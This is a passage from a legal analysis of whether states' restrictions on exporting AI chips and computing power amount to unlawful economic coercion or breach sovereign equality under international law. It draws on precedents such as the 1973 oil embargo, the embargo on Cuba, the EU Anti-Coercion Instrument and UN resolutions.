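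### Whether economic measures alone can be enough

On the narrowest view, economic measures never amount to intervention by themselves, because coercion covers only force, threats of force, support for armed groups and anything else that states have specifically agreed to include. Defenders of this view can cite the Nicaragua judgment, in which a total embargo did not amount to intervention, and the fact that many states regularly impose sanctions and regard them as lawful. A practical argument is that the Friendly Relations Declaration forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", so if sanctions were coercive, a state could not use them over another country's internal policies, even for an admirable purpose.

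Critics reply that this confuses a general rule with a list of past examples. Many governments now agree that some cyber operations against elections are unlawful intervention, although nobody was thinking of them in 1970. If coercion meant little more than force, the ban on intervention would add almost nothing to the ban on force. Krass made a similar point about cyber operations, which suggests that even a government that often imposes sanctions does not equate coercion with force.

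The critics also read the Nicaragua judgment more narrowly. The judges ruled on the economic action "here complained of", so different facts could lead to a different result. This is a fair reading of the words, but it is hard to think of many economic measures harsher than a complete trade embargo. A better distinction might be that the judges did not examine the embargo as a means of enforcing a particular demand.

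Some of the strongest evidence against the narrow view comes from Europe. Western governments long opposed General Assembly texts that treated economic pressure as unlawful. But when the European Commission proposed the anti-coercion regulation that the EU adopted in 2023, it described some economic coercion as a wrongful act under international law. It meant trade or investment restrictions that put enough pressure on another state to obtain something that state is free to refuse. The Commission did not say precisely how much pressure is enough, and the EU had an obvious interest in a rule that would protect it from American and Chinese pressure, but the position is still significant because European states used to resist it.

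An international court would probably still apply the narrow view to a refusal to sell that breaks no treaty. The Nicaragua holding supports that view, and states that impose sanctions continue to do so. The European position makes the opposite result arguable, mainly where a state attaches an explicit demand to the pressure.

### One refusal with three purposes

Suppose buyers in state B normally import 100,000 advanced AI chips a year from state A, and A stops the sales. No treaty obliges A to sell. Whether this is unlawful intervention depends largely on what A is trying to achieve.

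In one version, A withholds the chips to keep them out of B's army. This is very probably lawful. The extortion model does not apply, because A asks for nothing in return. The control model might apply, because B's military policy belongs to its reserved domain and A is deliberately making that policy harder to carry out. But B still commands its army, sets its own budget and can look for chips elsewhere, so A has declined to contribute to the policy without taking control of it. The analysis would change if A offered to resume sales once B disbanded a missile unit, because A would then be making a demand.

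In another version, A sets a quota of 50,000 chips and offers to double it if B aligns its export controls with A's. The AI Diffusion Rule contained an offer of this kind. B's export policy is plainly its own to decide, so the question is whether A has made an offer or a threat. If B had never bought chips from A, this would look like an offer. But B's companies used to buy 100,000 chips without conditions, so from their side A has taken half away and attached a political condition to its return.

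Helal would decide the question by asking what B was legally entitled to. Nothing in international law, he writes, prevents powerful states from using the needs of weaker ones to win their cooperation. In his view, inducements become coercive only when a state attaches conditions to a benefit it already owes or offers to lift a harm it inflicted unlawfully. On the assumed facts, A has done neither. A severity test would give more weight to what B loses by refusing. Losing half its supply might hold back B's data centres without bending its will, and most such quotas would probably fall short of coercion even on that test.

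In the last version, A refuses to sell until B repeals a tax. This has the full structure of extortion, with a demand about B's tax law and a harm that will continue until B complies. If the tax itself breached an obligation that B owed to A, the demand might fall outside the reserved domain. Otherwise only the threshold remains in dispute:

| Threshold | What B must show | Result if A refuses to sell until B repeals the tax |
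|---|---|---|
| Agreed list | Force, support for armed groups or another act that states specifically accept as coercive | No coercion |
| Breach of rights | A violation, or threatened violation, of rights that belong to B or its nationals | No coercion, unless A had promised to supply the chips |
| Unlawful means | At least one unlawful measure in A's overall strategy | No coercion from the refusal alone, but possible coercion if A adds an unlawful measure |
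| Severity | Serious harm, judged by its character, scale and effects | Coercion if the loss of chips is grave enough |

The tax version is plausible. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) explains that more than a dozen countries have such taxes, which usually apply only to the largest technology firms, such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. According to press reports, Trump had threatened in August 2025 that countries keeping digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory would face both higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips.

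Both threats fit the extortion model closely. The demand concerned tax policy, and Trump made it in public and named the harm that would follow. The tariff threat is easier to challenge, because he wrote that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals made with the Country". If a deal binds the United States and contains no exception that covers the tariff, he was threatening to break a legal obligation. That would meet both the breach-of-rights threshold and Helal's requirement of an unlawful instrument.

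A threat to withhold chips has no such weakness if no treaty promises them, even though losing chips might hurt a country more than losing some exports. On Helal's theory, the order of events could then matter. A chip restriction would be lawful pressure by itself, but it would form part of a composite breach if it were imposed alongside an unlawful tariff to force the repeal of the same tax.

The November 2026 chip rule raises the same issue in a milder form. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, it warned of penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The warning combines a threat with an implied demand about how governments supervise their data centres, which is ordinarily for them to decide. It is vaguer than the tax threats because it sets no deadline and does not specify what a government must do. Of the threatened measures, import restrictions are the most likely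 to conflict with a trade agreement, and therefore to count as coercion under a test based on legal rights.

### Dependence on one supplier

Dependence on a single supplier does not create a duty to supply. The Court said that a state may stop trading when it sees fit, and it made no exception for buyers with no other supplier. Dependence can matter only in the second part of the test, as evidence of how much pressure the target was under.

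A severity test takes account of the target state's resources and its dependence on the restricting state. Two countries might each lose access to 10,000 rented chips. One has its own data centres and can move most of the work within a month. The other runs its tax collection and hospital records on the rented chips and has no other provider, so it has the stronger claim under this test. Helal would treat the two alike, because he wants one objective standard for rich and poor states and finds nothing in international law that entitles weak states to help from powerful ones.

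Helal's approach lets a supplier know in advance what the law forbids. Under a severity test, the legality of a cut-off might depend on facts about the customer's computer systems that the supplier does not know. The test also needs to be applied carefully so that it does not penalize countries for preparing. A country that has spent years building spare capacity may suffer less from a cut-off, but that does not make the supplier's demand more legitimate.

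Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, shows how serious dependence can be. Starlink supplies communications rather than AI computing, but a government that depends on a foreign cloud provider is in a similar position. Journalists reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, denied the report.

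If the reports were accurate, the case for coercion would be stronger than in the tax disputes. A state normally decides who may exploit its minerals. Ukraine's army also relied on Starlink during an invasion, so few threats about a commercial service would be more severe. It would not matter that the service continued, because the extortion model covers threats as well as harm. On the narrow view, however, this threat would still be hard bargaining unless Ukraine or its citizens had a legal right to the service.

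Ukraine would also have difficulty proving its case. The tax threats were public, whereas the alleged Starlink threat was private, and the head of SpaceX denied it. Ukraine would have to show that American officials made the threat, that they linked it to the minerals deal, and that the United States would have been responsible for the cut-off. If SpaceX had stopped service for its own reasons, that would not be intervention by the United States.

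### Slowing a rival without making a demand

The main US controls on chips for China do not fit the extortion model well. The United States has not offered to lift them in return for a change in Chinese law or foreign policy. Its declared aims concern military security and technological superiority, and they include no demand that China could meet.

That leaves the control model, under which China has a serious argument. The decision to build an advanced chip industry arguably falls within China's reserved domain. The United States has openly tried to hold that industry back, so intent would not be hard to prove, and its export controls have had a substantial effect. Even scholarship that favours a broad idea of coercion treats the case as unresolved, because nobody has established how severe a loss of control must be to count as coercion.

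There is good reason to doubt that the controls qualify. In the clearest examples of coercion by control, the intervening state interferes with something that already belongs to the target, such as by altering its votes, arming rebels on its territory or recognising part of that territory as an independent country. A supplier that refuses to sell leaves the target's institutions alone and withholds something the target does not yet have. China can still decide to build chip factories, spend public money on them and train engineers, although it will progress more slowly and at greater cost.

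States routinely choose whom to arm, and their right to refuse to sell fighter aircraft does not depend on whether the buyer can find another seller. A country without fighters has less control over its own defence, and the refusal may be intended to have that effect. This right would also be hard to explain if a refusal to supply were enough to constitute unlawful intervention.

China has a stronger argument that the controls are unlawful intervention if the United States also stops others from supplying China. A country that loses one seller can usually turn to another, but American rules reach chips made in Taiwan and computing power rented in Norway, and Washington has encouraged the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own equipment. As the alternatives disappear, the combined effect looks more like an attempt to decide how much computing power another country may have than one state's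 decision about its own goods. Whether the United States may regulate those foreign goods is a separate question of jurisdiction. If it may not, the controls would be partly unlawful, and under Helal's theory the lawful refusals to supply could become part of the same breach. But Helal also requires a specific demand, and the controls on China do not appear to contain one.

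## What earlier embargoes and UN votes show

The International Court of Justice has not defined economic coercion since the Nicaragua judgment, so the best remaining evidence of whether it is lawful is how governments act and how they justify their actions. Customary law would forbid economic coercion if states had generally stopped using it because they believed the law required them to. Governments have argued about its legality for more than fifty years, and some have changed their position as they gained or lost the power to use it.

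### The Arab oil embargo

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land it had occupied since 1967. Eleven days later, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel withdrew and respected the rights of the Palestinians. Saudi Arabia and other Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States when it sent arms to Israel. They soon stopped selling to the Netherlands too, because they considered it pro-Israeli. Countries they regarded as friendly kept their normal supplies. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

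The embargo fits the extortion model well. The producers withheld a vital good, stated their demands and rewarded governments that moved towards meeting them. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation, and the producers then exempted all of them except the Netherlands from the next supply cut.

Lawyers debated whether the oil embargo was lawful in the American Journal of International Law in 1974. Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein, two American law professors, argued that it violated the UN Charter and the ban on coercive economic measures in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, because the producers were using oil to force other states to change their foreign policy.

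Ibrahim Shihata, an Egyptian lawyer who advised the Kuwait Fund for Arab Economic Development, replied that the embargo was lawful. He argued that no customary rule stopped a state from restricting exports for political reasons, and that Western governments did so routinely. He also argued that the Arab states were trying to recover their own territory and wanted other countries to stop supporting an unlawful occupation. In his view, no state had a sovereign right to give such support.

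The main question is whether the demand fell within the target's reserved domain. If international law already obliged the United States not to help Israel keep the land, the producers were asking it to comply with the law. If not, the United States was free to set its own policy towards Israel, and the embargo was an attempt to dictate that policy. Shihata's argument about occupation therefore convinces only those who accept his view of Israel's legal position, and it is weaker for the Netherlands, which the producers punished largely for its sympathies. A government that restricts chip exports today could still use his argument about state practice, because it does not depend on the Middle East conflict.

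*Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing* (Székely, 2024) recounts that the United States had resisted a broad reading of the UN declarations but embraced one during the embargo. American lawyers and officials cited the declarations as a prohibition on economic coercion, and there was even discussion of whether the embargo could justify a military response. The United States was using economic pressure against other countries at the same time, which Székely calls a double standard.

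The episode also led to a claim that importers had a right of equal access to raw materials. Székely finds a version of this in Article 6 of the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1974. Under that article, states share a responsibility to promote "the regular flow and access of all commercial goods". Article 32 repeats the ban on economic coercion.

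However, this Charter is a weak basis for a legal right to buy anything. It is a General Assembly resolution, separate from the UN Charter, and it passed by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. The United States voted against it, objecting mainly to the provisions on nationalising foreign property. *The Developed/Developing Divide on Unilateral Coercive Measures* (Hofer, 2017) cites a view from earlier scholarship that Article 32 expresses an ideal and is not binding.

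The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, while Israel still held most of the occupied land. No court ruled on the embargo. Importing countries responded mainly by protecting themselves, and in November 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks.

Székely suggests that if a state's economy depends on semiconductors, lawyers could treat them as they treated oil. The comparison fits rented computing power better than it fits chips. Oil is used up, so an embargo soon stops cars and factories, but a country that can no longer buy chips can keep using those it has. A customer loses rented computing power as soon as the supplier ends the service.

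### A supercomputer for India

The United States was already restricting other countries' access to compute in the 1980s. India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but such a machine could also help to model a nuclear explosion, and the Reagan administration argued for years about whether to allow the sale. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the Pentagon considered the sale a threat to national security because India had an active nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union.

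India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, a supercomputer with two processors, but in 1987 the US Commerce Department licensed only the one-processor X-MP/14, which India received. The United States wanted assurances about how India would use the computer, but it did not require India to give up its nuclear programme or join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two years later, the Bush administration faced the same question over Brazil and Israel.

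This resembles the American chip rule of January 2026, which lets China buy a chip a generation behind the best, subject to conditions on its use. In both cases the supplier tried to keep some of the commercial benefit while limiting the military risk. India also responded much as China has, by investing in its own industry. The state computing centre it set up in 1988 unveiled the country's first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

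India does not appear to have argued that a refusal would break international law. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, silence can be evidence that a state accepts a practice as lawful, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. India had less reason to protest on legal grounds once it had been offered a usable machine. The case is therefore only modest evidence that states may lawfully withhold powerful computers, and better evidence that supplier and buyer treated access as negotiable, since neither seems to have acted as if there were a duty to supply.

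### The embargo on Cuba

The United States imposed its embargo on Cuba in 1960, after Fidel Castro's government nationalised American property, according to Newsday. Its aims later went well beyond compensation. Under the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, the president can begin to lift the embargo only when Cuba has a transitional government that excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro, has released its political prisoners and has committed itself to free elections. Who may govern a state is one of the clearest matters within its reserved domain, although human rights treaties may limit a government's freedom to imprison its opponents.

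Cuba has put a resolution against the embargo to the General Assembly every year since 1992, apart from 2020, when the pandemic delayed the vote. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) gives the early and most recent results:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2017 | 191 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
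| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

The resolution cites sovereign equality, non-interference in internal affairs, and freedom of trade and navigation. In 2026, when Cuba persuaded the Assembly to reopen the subject, Singapore's representative cited sovereign equality and non-intervention to explain the support of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo, as Havana Leads Outcry*. Some supporters go further and call the embargo illegal. Later that year, in the October debate, Eritrea's representative, speaking for a group of states that includes Cuba, called the tightening of the embargo "one of the most serious, prolonged, and systematic violations of international law", according to Xinhua's *U.S. embargo on Cuba draws overwhelming UN condemnation for 34th straight year* (2026).

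The votes for the Cuba resolution may be weaker evidence of opinio juris than they look, because European governments long gave a narrow reason for voting in favour. They described American trade policy towards Cuba as essentially a matter between the two countries and objected to the laws that penalised European companies for doing business there. They had made a similar objection in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A government that votes for the resolution on these grounds may believe that the United States can refuse to trade with Cuba but cannot make others refuse too.

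Even the American vote is hard to interpret. In 2016, as President Obama restored relations with Cuba, the United States abstained for the first time on a resolution condemning its embargo. The abstention reflected a change of policy, not of legal opinion, as the American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the General Assembly that US policy towards Cuba fully complied with the Charter and international law.

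The fall in support for the resolution since then also seems to have more to do with politics than law. Germany, Italy and Latvia abstained for the first time in 2026, while Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco and Slovenia were among the 17 states that voted against it. Amiri (2026), in *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out*, links the change to an American campaign to influence the vote. Support fell by 35 votes in a year as Washington was increasing pressure on Cuba, including on its fuel supplies, to force changes to the political system. If votes reflected only what states thought the law allowed, these harsher measures should have increased support, or at least not reduced it so much.

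The drop does not prove that those governments now think the embargo is lawful. In the debate earlier in 2026, the European Union's representative acknowledged that the embargo harmed Cubans but criticised Cuba's position on Russia's war against Ukraine. That position is a reason to withhold political support from Cuba, but it has no bearing on whether the embargo breaches the duty of non-intervention.

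The United States also defends itself mostly on the facts. "There is no blockade," its ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Assembly in October 2026, pointing to more than $876 million of American exports to Cuba in the first eight months of the year. He blamed the country's poverty on its government. Waltz was denying that the United States was strangling Cuba's economy, not claiming a right to do so. By the reasoning in the Nicaragua judgment, such a denial does little to weaken a rule against coercion.

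The UN votes have not ended the embargo on Cuba, whose government put the damage between March 2025 and February 2026 at $8 billion. The votes have given Cuba a record of diplomatic support that most countries facing chip restrictions lack, but they have not produced a ruling or an agreed legal test.

### Resolutions on unilateral coercive measures

The Assembly also condemns economic pressure in general terms, in two series of resolutions. The UN calls such pressure a "unilateral coercive measure" when a state or group of states applies it without Security Council authority, and critics usually use the term as a condemnation.

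The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, sponsors an annual General Assembly resolution on human rights and unilateral coercive measures. Hofer, then a doctoral researcher at Ghent University, traced the voting. In 1996, 57 states voted in favour, 45 voted against and 59 abstained. By 2017, about 130 developing countries voted in favour and about 50 states voted against, mainly the United States, EU members and their allies.

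China and the Group of 77, a larger coalition of developing countries, sponsor the other resolution every two years, on economic coercion against developing countries. In Hofer's account, typically about 130 states supported it, only the United States and Israel opposed it, and around 50, including the EU's members, abstained.

The Assembly divided similarly on 16 June 2025, when it voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to create an annual day against unilateral coercive measures. The second observance was on 4 December 2026, according to RAPSI's *Учрежденный ГА ООН День борьбы с односторонними санкциями отмечается 4 декабря* (2026).

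American diplomats have explained their votes by citing "the sovereign right of States to conduct their economic relations freely" and the need to protect national security. Finland, explaining the EU's position in 1999, said that "any coercive economic measure should be condemned", but since 2007 the EU has called unilateral measures "admissible in certain circumstances", for example to fight terrorism, stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction or uphold human rights and democracy.

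Hofer concludes that the resolutions do not show that a ban is emerging. Only slightly more than two-thirds of UN members vote for them, and few of the states that impose most sanctions do. The EU's abstentions are too ambiguous to count as acceptance, especially since the EU keeps adopting sanctions.

Another problem is that the human rights resolutions do not identify which measures break the law. They urge states to stop "any unilateral measures not in accordance with international law", and a government can support this wording while maintaining that its own measures are lawful. Other passages refer to broad principles such as non-intervention, but applying that principle requires deciding what counts as coercion.

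Critics sometimes state their legal claim more directly, as 28 countries did in a joint statement that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, delivered on 1 October 2026. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports that they called such measures unlawful, described them as interference in other countries' internal affairs and demanded their immediate and complete removal. They also complained about secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders who deal with a target, and about the growing use of tariffs to coerce.

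The statement shows what these governments say the law is, but they are a narrow group. Xinhua's *中方在联大三委作共同发言 敦促遏止单边强制措施* (2026) lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Egypt, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the participants. Many of the participants are targets of Western sanctions and have an obvious interest in a ban. India, South Africa, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand did not join. Seven weeks later the United States introduced new chip licence requirements for the last five.

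### Western governments condemn economic coercion

Western governments changed how they spoke about economic coercion when they became targets themselves. China restricted imports of Australian goods after Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It also blocked trade with Lithuania in a dispute over the use of the name "Taiwan". In Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, expressed concern about a "disturbing rise in incidents of economic coercion" and called on all countries to refrain from it.

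The G7 leaders did not call economic coercion illegal. Cogan (2024), in *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion*, finds that Western drafters also avoided taking a position on legality in several statements from that year. They avoided naming China too, but implied that Chinese measures were improper while American ones were acceptable. Cogan also thinks the wording concealed a disagreement, because the EU's idea of economic coercion is broader than Washington's and might cover some American measures.

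The EU went further with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation that entered into force in December 2023. Under the European Commission's December 2021 proposal, economic coercion requires a foreign state to apply or threaten measures that affect trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The pressure must also interfere with the target's legitimate sovereign choices.

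Leiden Law Blog's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* explains how officials would judge a case under the proposed instrument. They would consider how severe and lasting the pressure was, whether it formed part of a pattern, and how far it intruded on European sovereignty. They would also ask whether the foreign state had a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and had seriously tried to settle the dispute first. If negotiations failed, the EU could respond with trade or investment restrictions.

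An American threat to withhold chips from France unless it repealed its digital services tax would meet the two basic conditions, because it would affect trade and its purpose would be the repeal of a particular law. The AI Diffusion Rule offered more chips to countries such as Poland if they aligned their export controls. This is a harder case, because the United States could have replied that preventing the diversion of military technology is a recognised concern. Controls that only keep chips from a foreign army would probably fall outside the definition, because they do not seek a particular act from the target.

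The Commission's claim that some economic coercion breaches international law is stronger evidence of legal belief than the G7 statement, because the EU based legislation on that claim and its planned responses depend on it. The EU can excuse a breach of its own trade obligations as a countermeasure only if the foreign pressure was unlawful. This also gives the EU a motive to find the pressure unlawful.

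The EU uses economic pressure as well. It gives some developing countries lower tariffs if they adopt labour, environmental and human rights policies it favours, and can withdraw the benefit if they fall short. Leiden Law Blog warns that these countries could use the EU's definition against it. The EU could answer that the benefit is voluntary, or that many of the policies are already treaty obligations. But its position would be more convincing as a statement of law if it accepted the same limits on its own conduct.

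### China as critic and user

China has long presented non-intervention as a basic principle of its foreign policy. In a 2016 declaration, China and Russia argued that international law excludes unilateral coercive measures "not based on international law", and that such measures can undermine Security Council sanctions. Chinese officials also interpret interference very broadly. When Britain expanded a visa scheme for Hong Kong residents in 2022, the Chinese embassy called the move gross interference and a serious breach of international law, although Britain was deciding whom to admit to its own territory.

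In *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*, Seppänen and Smith (2025) find that such statements reflect a distinctive doctrine and are not just rhetoric. Under this doctrine, whether interference is prohibited depends on who is interfering with whom, in what context and for what purpose. The doctrine has roots in developing countries' concerns about powerful states, but Seppänen and Smith consider it difficult to reconcile with existing international law.

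The doctrine would let China condemn American chip controls as a dominant power's attempt to hold back a developing country, while defending its own controls as protection against that power. It makes some sense to treat pressure from a stronger state as more serious, as severity tests for coercion do. But a rule that binds only some states is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, and it becomes harder to apply as China grows stronger.

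China now uses export controls extensively. It passed a general Export Control Law in 2020 and has since added rules on goods with both military and civilian uses. Outside scholars Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe the system as a response to American controls and conclude that its main purpose is to enable "deterrence and coercion in economic warfare". The Chinese government does not describe its aims in those terms.

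Rare earths are the clearest example. These metals are used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment, and China dominates their processing. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it announced much wider controls, under which foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would have decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

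The Chinese commerce ministry defended the October measures as a lawful improvement to its export control system and denied that they were a ban. American officials condemned them as economic coercion. Each government was making the other's usual argument, although their measures had much in common. Both governments claimed authority over foreign-made goods and cited national security.

China did not publish a formal demand, but it announced the controls ten days after the United States extended its own restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and three weeks before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. In November 2025 China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. China was therefore able to trade the controls for a change in American policy, whatever its original purpose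 in imposing them.

### Legal belief or politics

The precedents do not support a general customary ban on economic pressure. Arab oil producers, the United States, the EU and China have all used it when they had something others needed. Developing countries that condemn it in the UN General Assembly often cannot exert much pressure themselves, so their restraint is weak evidence that they feel legally bound.

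The narrower ban in the 1970 Declaration, on coercing a state into giving up its sovereign rights, has better support. Neither the United States nor China has claimed a right to do this. Each describes its own measures as security policy and the other's as coercion. Such accusations can support a rule even when they are hypocritical, but they do little to establish where coercion begins, because each government defines coercion to exclude its own conduct.

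The United States might claim exemption from any stricter rule as a persistent objector. It has voted against the resolutions on unilateral coercive measures for decades and has explained why, but an objection counts only if it is consistent. In 1973 American lawyers and officials treated the UN declarations as a prohibition on economic coercion, and in 2023 their government joined the G7's call at Hiroshima for all countries to refrain from it. A target state could cite both against the United States. The American government would answer that the Hiroshima statement was political and that the United States has never accepted that its own sanctions or export controls are coercive.

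These precedents are more useful to a government facing a demand than to one that has simply lost a supplier. France could point to the EU's definition and the G7's own words if Washington made chip sales depend on the repeal of a tax. The precedents would help China less against a refusal to sell it advanced chips for security reasons, because China claims the same freedom to restrict sales of its rare earths.

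## Sovereign equality and the claim to a right of access

A government that cannot prove coercion may still object to being ranked. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted every country into one of three tiers of access to advanced chips, which the United States drew up alone. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argues that such a system undermines the right to development and sovereign equality, which Article 2(1) of the UN Charter recognises. He reasons that a country without powerful chips cannot train competitive models or build the means to run them at scale. The tiers also closely followed countries' political alignment with Washington, and a country in the middle tier had no right to an explanation or an appeal.

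Kumar concedes that states may control what leaves their territory and that international law limits this power only modestly. The tiers never took effect, but the argument remains relevant because the United States still classifies countries, most recently when it introduced chip licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian states in November 2026.

### What Article 2(1) protects

The Charter does not define sovereign equality. The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration explains it as equality of rights and duties, whatever the economic, social or political differences between states. Each state has the rights of full sovereignty and may choose its own political and economic system.

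Sovereign equality means that states have equal legal standing. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India. In 2012, the International Court of Justice also traced state immunity to sovereign equality when it held that Italian courts should not have let victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany.

States' equal standing does not determine how a scarce product should be divided. If the world made 5 million advanced chips in a year and divided them equally among the UN's 193 members, each would get about 26,000, or roughly two for every resident of Nauru and one for every 56,000 Indians. Dividing them by population or need would look fairer to most people, but nothing in Article 2(1) supports one method over another.

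Kumar's better argument is that the United States discriminated by treating countries differently without their consent. International law does contain hierarchies, such as the five permanent seats on the Security Council, but states agreed to those by treaty. However, the tiers ranked countries as customers and did not change their legal rights. Poland, in the middle tier, would have lost the chance to buy some chips but kept its vote, its immunity and its power to regulate its own data centres.

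Trade treaties also suggest that sovereign equality does not require states to treat their trading partners equally. Many contain a most-favoured-nation clause, in which each party promises to treat the other's trade as well as it treats any other state's. Governments would hardly need to negotiate such clauses if equal treatment were already required.

Article 2(1) can still protect more than votes and immunity. In 2013 Australian agents seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The International Court of Justice thought it plausible that sovereign equality gave Timor-Leste a right to communicate with its lawyers without interference, and it ordered Australia to keep the material sealed. By analogy, reading another state's confidential files on a rented server might infringe its sovereign equality. However, the documents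 already belonged to Timor-Leste's legal team, whereas a government refused chips is asking for something it doesn't yet have.

### Texts on sharing technology

If Article 2(1) gives no right of access, another source might. Kumar relies on the right to development, and governments can cite several other texts, the newest from 2024. In March of that year, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China led the second, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). In September, members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology.

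| Text | What it provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), Article 15 | Everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress | Yes, for its parties; the United States has not ratified it |
| Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States (1974), Article 13 | Every state's right to benefit from advances in science and technology | No |
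| Declaration on the Right to Development (1986) | A right of individuals and peoples to take part in and enjoy development; a duty of states to co-operate | No |
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | A resolve to close gaps between countries in AI | No |
| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | A call for help with AI capacity and for a "non-discriminatory business environment" | No |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Commitments to build AI skills and high-performance computing in developing countries | No |

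As a treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds its parties, which include China as well as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all three of which are part of the chip supply chain. The UN committee that monitors the covenant wrote in 1990 that international co-operation is an obligation of all states, especially those able to help others. Several wealthy governments rejected such a legal duty when states negotiated the covenant's complaints procedure.

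Even in the committee's view, the right belongs to individuals, and states need only realise it progressively, within their resources. A Dutch refusal to sell a lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker falls well short of denying anyone the benefits of science. A supplier state would be more open to a claim that it had violated the right if it abruptly cut off a model that foreign hospitals relied on for diagnosis, provided the covenant bound that state and protected patients abroad.

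The right to development has a similar structure. The 1986 Declaration describes it as a human right of individuals and peoples. It says that states have a duty to co-operate in removing obstacles to development, but does not specify what any of them must provide. The General Assembly adopted it by 146 votes to 1, with the United States voting against and 8 states abstaining. The right does bind the parties to the African human rights charter, none of which is a leading supplier of AI chips. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Council sent the Assembly a draft treaty on the right, which suggests that the treaty's supporters do not think existing law is enough.

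Article 13 of the 1974 Charter comes closest to an entitlement, because it gives the right to states. But it provides only that suppliers "should" facilitate developing countries' access, with regard for the legitimate interests of those who hold the technology.

The two AI resolutions have broader support, so they could in principle be better evidence of customary law, but their wording and the conduct around them make that unlikely. Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, described 78/311 as unanimous and non-binding. The General Assembly draft of that resolution covered only non-military AI, so a supplier can still argue that the same chips have military uses.

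The United States supported resolution 78/311 while its chip controls were in force. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that American restrictions did not fit the resolution's call for a fair and open business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He objected to a proposed limit on American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The sponsors of the two resolutions therefore accepted the same text but disagreed about whether it prohibited the American restrictions.

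### The bargain over nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains the closest thing to a right of access to a sensitive technology. Kumar cites it as an earlier case of powerful states classifying the others. Many developing countries objected that the treaty locked in the advantage of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, but the developing countries that joined received something in exchange.

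Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The first paragraph of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination. The second commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes, and gives them the right to take part in it.

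The first paragraph protects a party's freedom to build a reactor if it can. This freedom does not oblige others to help, just as a newspaper's right to publish prevents the government from closing it but does not oblige a paper mill to supply it. The second paragraph gives the party a claim on the co-operation of others. States treated the freedom as something they already had, but they created the claim by agreement, in return for duties.

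The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (December 2024) recognises that every state has an "inalienable right" to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. Both phrases come from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty uses "inalienable" only in the article's first paragraph, for the right to use nuclear energy, and not for the exchange described in the second. The resolution also omits the suppliers' undertaking to facilitate that exchange, and extends the right from the treaty's parties to all states and from nuclear energy to any technology.

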